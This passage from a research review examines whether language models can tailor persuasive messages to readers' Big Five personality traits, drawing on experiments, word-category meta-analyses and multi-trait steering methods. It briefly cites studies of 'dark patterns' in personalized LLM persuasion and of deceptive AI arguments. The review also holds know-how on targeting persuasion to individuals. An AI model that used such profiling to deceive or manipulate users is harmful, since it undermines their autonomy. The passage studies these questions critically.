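The largest of these experiments measured what people produced rather than what they thought of the chatbot. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, paired 1,258 Americans with GPT-4o to make advertisements for a think tank. They randomly set each of the model's five traits to high or low, independently of the others, and had other people rate the 7,266 advertisements.

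Neither hypothesis fits the results. Conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious AI, as similarity would predict, but open people also wrote better text with it. Extraverts made worse advertisements with the conscientious AI. This was the largest effect in the study, at 0.39 standard deviations, but it compares the two ends of the extraversion scale, so the effect for most people would be smaller. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are "too coarse" to explain which pairs work well.

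In the three worst pairings, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and followed instructions slightly more. That could explain the poor advertisements, since a partner who objects less lets more bad ideas through. However, the personality prompts changed the AI's language only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the researchers' measures. The results of each pairing were also hard to predict and might differ with another model. Finally, the experiment measured the quality of joint work, which doesn't necessarily indicate how persuasive the AI is.

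### Models persuading models

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports much stronger links between personality and persuasion, but the debaters and their audience were all language models. The researchers gave the models personas and had them argue about moral dilemmas. Personas high in openness, agreeableness and extraversion were more persuasive, while neurotic and unconscientious ones were less so.

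These results can't replace an experiment with people. A model that has learned from human writing that agreeable people are convincing may concede to an agreeable opponent for that reason, whether or not a human listener would be persuaded. Extraversion was associated with success in the simulated debates but made no detectable difference when GPT-5 argued with a thousand British adults.

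## Where trait theory fits text generation poorly

Psychologists developed the Big Five to summarise how people differ, which is a different problem from deciding what to write to one particular reader. This mismatch may explain some of the disappointing results for personality matching. If so, better models and larger experiments won't remove them.

### The words extraverts use

Mairesse and Walker based the rules of their program PERSONAGE on studies of how people with different personalities talk and write. *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions* distinguishes such research on language production from research on perception, which examines what people infer about someone from their language. Which language persuades people is a third question. Extraverts may write "party" often, and a text that uses the word often may sound extraverted, but a phone advertisement might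 still persuade extraverts more by describing battery life than by mentioning parties.

Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022) pooled both kinds of research in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, a meta-analysis of 31 samples with 85,724 people. They correlated the Big Five with 52 of LIWC's word categories in English. The table shows some of the correlations, corrected for unreliable personality scores.

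| Trait and word category | Correlation with people's own trait scores | Correlation with observers' impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, social words | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Extraversion, number of words | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion, anger | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Openness, tentative words | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness, swearing | −0.11 | −0.35 |
| Agreeableness, anger | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| Emotional stability, "I" | −0.10 | −0.29 |

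Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, where variance is the standard deviation squared. A correlation of 0.2 would account for

0.2² = 0.04

or 4 per cent of the variance, and none of the correlations with self-reported traits is even that large. The strongest, 0.14, accounts for 2 per cent. All 52 categories together explained 5.1 per cent of the variance in self-reported traits on average. That is equivalent to a correlation of √0.051, or 0.23, which is about what language models achieve when they infer traits from social media posts.

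For observers' impressions, the figure was 38.5 per cent. People apparently have firm ideas about how extraverts sound, and real extraverts only partly match them. Only 20 of the 260 pairings of trait and word category were correlated in both self-reports and impressions. But the figures for impressions are much less precise, because they come from five samples with 1,637 people. Some of the language was spoken, so observers may also have reacted to people's voices.

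For a chatbot's voice, the weak correlations between language and self-reported personality hardly matter, because the aim is to give users a certain impression. PERSONAGE's extraverted recommendation of Amy's Bread was twice as long as the introverted one. This is a poor imitation of extraverts' writing, which is barely longer than other people's, but it fits what observers expect and how extraverts talk. In Koutsoumpis and colleagues' spoken samples, extraversion correlated with word count at 0.23.

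Neither column of the table shows how to write a message to an extraverted reader. A similar problem affects *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, which chose its "persuasive" word categories from descriptions of the traits and so assumed that words about thinking would appeal to open readers. But open people hardly use such words more than others do (0.01), so the two models that used fewer of them for open readers may not have made a mistake.

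Extraverts preferred the extraverted advertisements that GPT-3 wrote for Matz and colleagues, but this doesn't show which words caused the preference, or whether the words mattered more than the features they described. Trait-based wording could also have an effect if small differences in many words add up, and Koutsoumpis and colleagues found mostly stronger correlations in longer texts. To find out which words matter, researchers would have to vary one kind of word at a time and test whether its effect depends on the reader's trait.

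### From a trait to an argument

Even a complete list of the right words would not settle what the message should argue. Xu and colleagues describe the missing step as a chain:

trait → motive → argument

A conscientious person might want an orderly day, and a smartwatch that handles calls, payments and health data in one place would help with that. Hirsh and colleagues worked out motives like this before writing their phone advertisements. They linked conscientiousness to order, efficiency and achievement, and openness to creativity, novelty and intellectual exploration, and wrote arguments to suit.

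A prompt with only a pair of adjectives leaves the model to work out which reasons would move a reader with that trait. Xu and colleagues think the model doesn't do this and uses the adjectives only as cues for style. In their first experiment, ten psychology graduate students all identified the intended trait level of every message, but only one of the four combinations of trait and topic showed a matching effect. A message can therefore express a trait clearly without giving the reader a better reason to act.

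Xu and colleagues go further and say that current language models have no means of building the whole chain. That conclusion is too strong to draw from the output of one model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Some of the messages in these experiments seem to include a motive. GPT-3.5 Turbo's advertisement for a disorganised visitor to Rome offers a weekend without schedules, which would appeal to someone who hates planning. In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote to conscientious people that a flu vaccine protects others too, and to careless people that a quick injection would save them trouble. These older models could apparently connect a trait to a motive when the topic made the link obvious.

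Semantic anchoring doesn't fill the gap, because it gives every reader the same basic facts. Xu and colleagues suggest a different remedy for future work, in which the model plans the argument before writing. An invented prompt of this kind:

> The reader is highly conscientious. List three things such a person might want from a smartwatch. Choose the one this watch provides best, and write the advertisement around it.

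Today's reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and listing three plausible motives is easy for them. The harder problem is that the trait may not reveal the reader's motive. One extravert wants a phone for parties and another wants it for sales calls, and no amount of reasoning about the number 4.2 will tell them apart. If a trait affects the response only through the motive, and the relationships are linear, then

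correlation of trait and response = correlation of trait and motive × correlation of motive and response

Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with a motive, and the motive has a correlation of 0.4 with people's responses to a message. If the trait is related to responses only through the motive, its correlation with them is 0.12. The trait would then account for 1.4 per cent of the variance in responses, and the motive for 16 per cent. A better language model can write a better argument for a given motive, but it can't strengthen the correlation between the trait and the motive.

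In the investment experiment, GPT-5.4 turned people's values and circumstances into effective arguments but adapted only its style to their personality. A direct test would compare messages written from the trait alone, from the trait and a plan, and from what the reader says they want.

The link between people's traits and a product's features can also be stored outside the model. Meguellati and colleagues describe a system that keeps these connections in a database called a knowledge graph, which supplies the points for the model to emphasise. Their experiments compared only the finished advertisements, so they don't show whether the graph helped.

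The same researchers ran a second experiment, with 800 participants, in which the advertisements used general principles of persuasion, such as authority, consensus and scarcity, instead of personality profiles. Participants preferred the AI's advertisements to human ones 59.1 per cent of the time, whereas the AI had only matched people when it wrote for a trait. This doesn't prove that general principles work better than tailoring, because the researchers didn't compare the AI's two kinds of advertisement with each other, and those in the second experiment also included pictures. But general principles don't require a personality questionnaire, so tailoring has to persuade better than they do to justify the extra work.

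### What five scores leave out

Suppose two readers both score 3 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI-2. One scores 5 for sociability, 1 for assertiveness and 3 for energy level, and the other scores 1, 5 and 3. The first reader would probably like an advertisement about meeting friends, and the second would probably like one about running a meeting. A generator that receives only the overall score would treat both readers as average and might not tailor the message at all.

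Frising and Balcells suspect a similar problem in their steering experiments. Each Big Five trait combines different questionnaire items, so a vector for the whole trait produces a kind of average personality, and they suggest working with individual items instead. Matz and colleagues also used only broad traits. They expect more detailed profiles to make messages more persuasive, but they didn't test this. Facet scores are likely to be less reliable than trait scores, since each BFI-2 facet has only four items.

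Matz and colleagues tested some alternatives to the Big Five. The 192 people who rated the sneaker advertisements also judged messages about exercise and climate change, all written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The exercise messages suited either people who focus on achieving good outcomes or people who focus on preventing bad ones, a difference called regulatory focus. The five climate speeches appealed to five moral foundations, the considerations people use to judge right and wrong, and participants divided 100 points among the speeches. The table shows, in standard deviations, how strongly people preferred messages that matched them.

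| What the message matched | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory focus | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.32 |
| Purity | −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.12 |
| Political ideology | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.37 |

The fifth foundation, care, had no significant effect either. For comparison, the slopes for openness and extraversion were both 0.19 for sneakers. Because the topics and rating methods differed, we can't tell from these slopes which kind of profile is better, but moral foundations had no dramatic advantage.

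That is somewhat surprising, because a moral foundation practically supplies the argument. The speech about fairness is about how climate change hurts poor communities most, and the one about loyalty is about protecting the places people love. Extraversion doesn't supply a reason to buy sneakers in the same way. Perhaps GPT-3.5's speeches were too formulaic, or most people accept several of these reasons at once. Political ideology, which can be measured with a single question, worked about as well as the 30-item questionnaire on moral foundations.

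Matching again had less effect on money than on ratings. When 196 people read all five speeches one at a time, each standard deviation of liberalism added about $2, on a scale up to $100, to what they would donate to politicians using liberal rather than conservative arguments. In the preregistered experiment, where each person read only one speech, matching to ideology raised ratings by 0.23 standard deviations but had no significant effect on donations (0.08). The iPhone advertisements matched to extraversion produced the same pattern, so using ideology instead of personality doesn't solve that problem.

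Values have the best record of the alternatives, based on Ding and Pan's car survey and, less clearly, the investment experiment. Need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard, might help decide how much argument to include, though not which argument. Matz and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

The Big Five also leave out what people already think. Two people with identical personalities can hold opposite views on immigration, and a message that persuades one may annoy the other. Wei and colleagues cite a study of deceptive AI arguments in which persuasion depended on people's prior position, their knowledge of the topic and how much it concerned them. The comparison of AI with human experts produced similar results.

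Moods and circumstances change faster than personality traits, which may be why Big Five scores added so little to the physical activity messages that Hofer and colleagues tested.

The best argument for using the Big Five is that they apply to almost any topic. A person's views on immigration are little help in selling them sneakers, and few companies could ask everyone about their motives for buying every product. A personality score is useful mainly when nothing more specific is available, and in a conversation a chatbot can usually learn something more specific by asking.

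### One sentence per trait

Nobody is only an extravert. Matz and colleagues originally planned to give ChatGPT each participant's whole profile, such as high openness, low extraversion and average conscientiousness. In their pre-tests, the advertisements had one sentence for openness, then one for extraversion and finally one for conscientiousness. An invented example shows the difference:

> Rome is full of magnificent art. You can enjoy a quiet evening in your room. Your itinerary is flexible but clear.

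> Be at the gallery when it opens, and you may have the Caravaggios to yourself.

The second version gives an open introvert a reason that neither trait suggests on its own, since it is meant for someone who both cares about Caravaggio and dislikes crowds.

Xu and colleagues also wrote for one trait at a time and give the same reason, but they cite Matz and colleagues, so this isn't clearly independent evidence. The original observation concerns ChatGPT in 2023 and comes from Matz and colleagues' own reading of the advertisements. They dropped the idea of writing for several traits at once before testing whether readers minded.

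Hofer and colleagues later gave complete profiles to GPT-4o, and Rahman and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.4, but neither group reported whether the model combined the traits or just listed them.

The most detailed recent test, by Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) in *FATE-5*, concerns the speaker's personality. Their system converts five scores from 0 to 100 into 64 "soft prompt" tokens, lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of the prompt. They first trained the part that produces these tokens on dialogues and on questionnaire answers that fit each profile, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the text sound more natural.

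One study tested whether three open models from 2024 kept the personality profiles assigned to them. It gave the models random target profiles, had them fill in two questionnaires not used in training, and compared the results with the targets. Fifty-nine people also evaluated one of the models, Llama 3 8B, by reading dialogues between two characters and judging which character showed more of a trait.

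| Method | Typical error in the profile (0 to 100) | Raters chose the right character | Naturalness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores written in the prompt | 18.0 to 25.4 | 73% | 74 |
| Steering vectors | 26.8 to 28.8 | 79% | 20 |
| FATE-5 | 8.9 to 12.4 | 79% | 68 |

A model that always scored 50 on every trait would have an error of 100/√12, or 28.9. Prompting was therefore only moderately better than ignoring the profile, and steering was hardly better. FATE-5's advantage on the questionnaires was large, but Cho and colleagues had trained it to answer other questionnaires correctly. Its lead over prompting among the human raters was only five points, which could be due to chance with roughly 200 judgements per method.

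Language models judged the dialogues, and without the questionnaire training, accuracy fell from 75 to 51 per cent, about the level of guessing. But each dialogue had a topic chosen to bring out one trait, and the judges rated only that trait. The experiment shows that a model can maintain five trait scores at once, but not whether they combine into one believable person. It also didn't measure persuasion.

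Steering several traits involves a compromise between keeping the traits separate and steering them effectively. Bhandari and colleagues removed all the overlap between their trait directions, but this made steering much less effective. Feng and colleagues left some overlap and found the side effects tolerable. When they made a model more nervous, it also became more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18 per cent as large.

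A good multi-trait message may also be hard to test. With three levels for each of five traits there are

3⁵ = 243

possible profiles, and 20 readers for each would already mean 4,860 people. Researchers could start with two traits and check whether a message for open introverts does better with them than a message for open people or one for introverts. If it doesn't, choosing the single most useful trait is good enough.

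### Other languages and other people

Most of the persuasion experiments used English messages. The main exception is by Xu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write messages in Chinese and tested them on 618 people in China. They also found matching effects, but their participants were mostly young graduates.

The Chinese version of the questionnaire had alphas between 0.77 and 0.90, similar to those of English versions, so people answered its items consistently. This doesn't prove that the five traits are the best way to describe personality in China, or that a score of 4 means the same there as in Britain. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in support of the model's validity across cultures, but their own experiments didn't test it.

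Alpha can be low because a scale has too few items, as with the TIPI's two openness items, rather than because of cultural differences or a poor translation. Those two items had an alpha of only 0.42 among the Italian Facebook users that Marengo and colleagues studied, but the questionnaire's own manual gives a similar 0.45, according to the supplement by Koutsoumpis and colleagues.

The adjectives used to describe a trait can skew results even when the questionnaire works. Xu and colleagues described people low in openness as "down-to-earth and traditional". Where people admire tradition, a message written to fit that description may appeal to nearly everyone. Their participants preferred the traditional vaccine message overall, by 0.82 to 1.01 standard deviations in the first experiment. The researchers also suggest that Chinese norms about public health may make conscientious messages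 more attractive. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in a second country to tell how much of these preferences comes from Chinese culture and how much from the topic of vaccines.

Links between word counts and personality traits transfer even less well between languages. In English, frequent use of "I" goes with lower emotional stability. Italians usually leave the pronoun out because the verb ending shows who is speaking, so "I'm tired" is "sono stanco". A developer who added the Italian word for "I" to make a text sound anxious would mainly make it sound odd.

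In one of the few direct comparisons between languages, Nagao and colleagues studied English and Japanese dialogues and concluded that language does not affect expressed personality uniformly. A prompt that works in one language therefore needs to be tested again in the other. However, they used a language model as the judge, and it may have applied English speakers' stereotypes to the Japanese text.

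A company in Milan or Osaka can use personality scores without settling whether the five factors are universal. It needs a questionnaire whose scores predict which message its own customers prefer. It can check whether a questionnaire does this by running the interaction test with messages that local writers have reviewed. If two local traits predict those preferences better than the Big Five, the company should use those traits instead.
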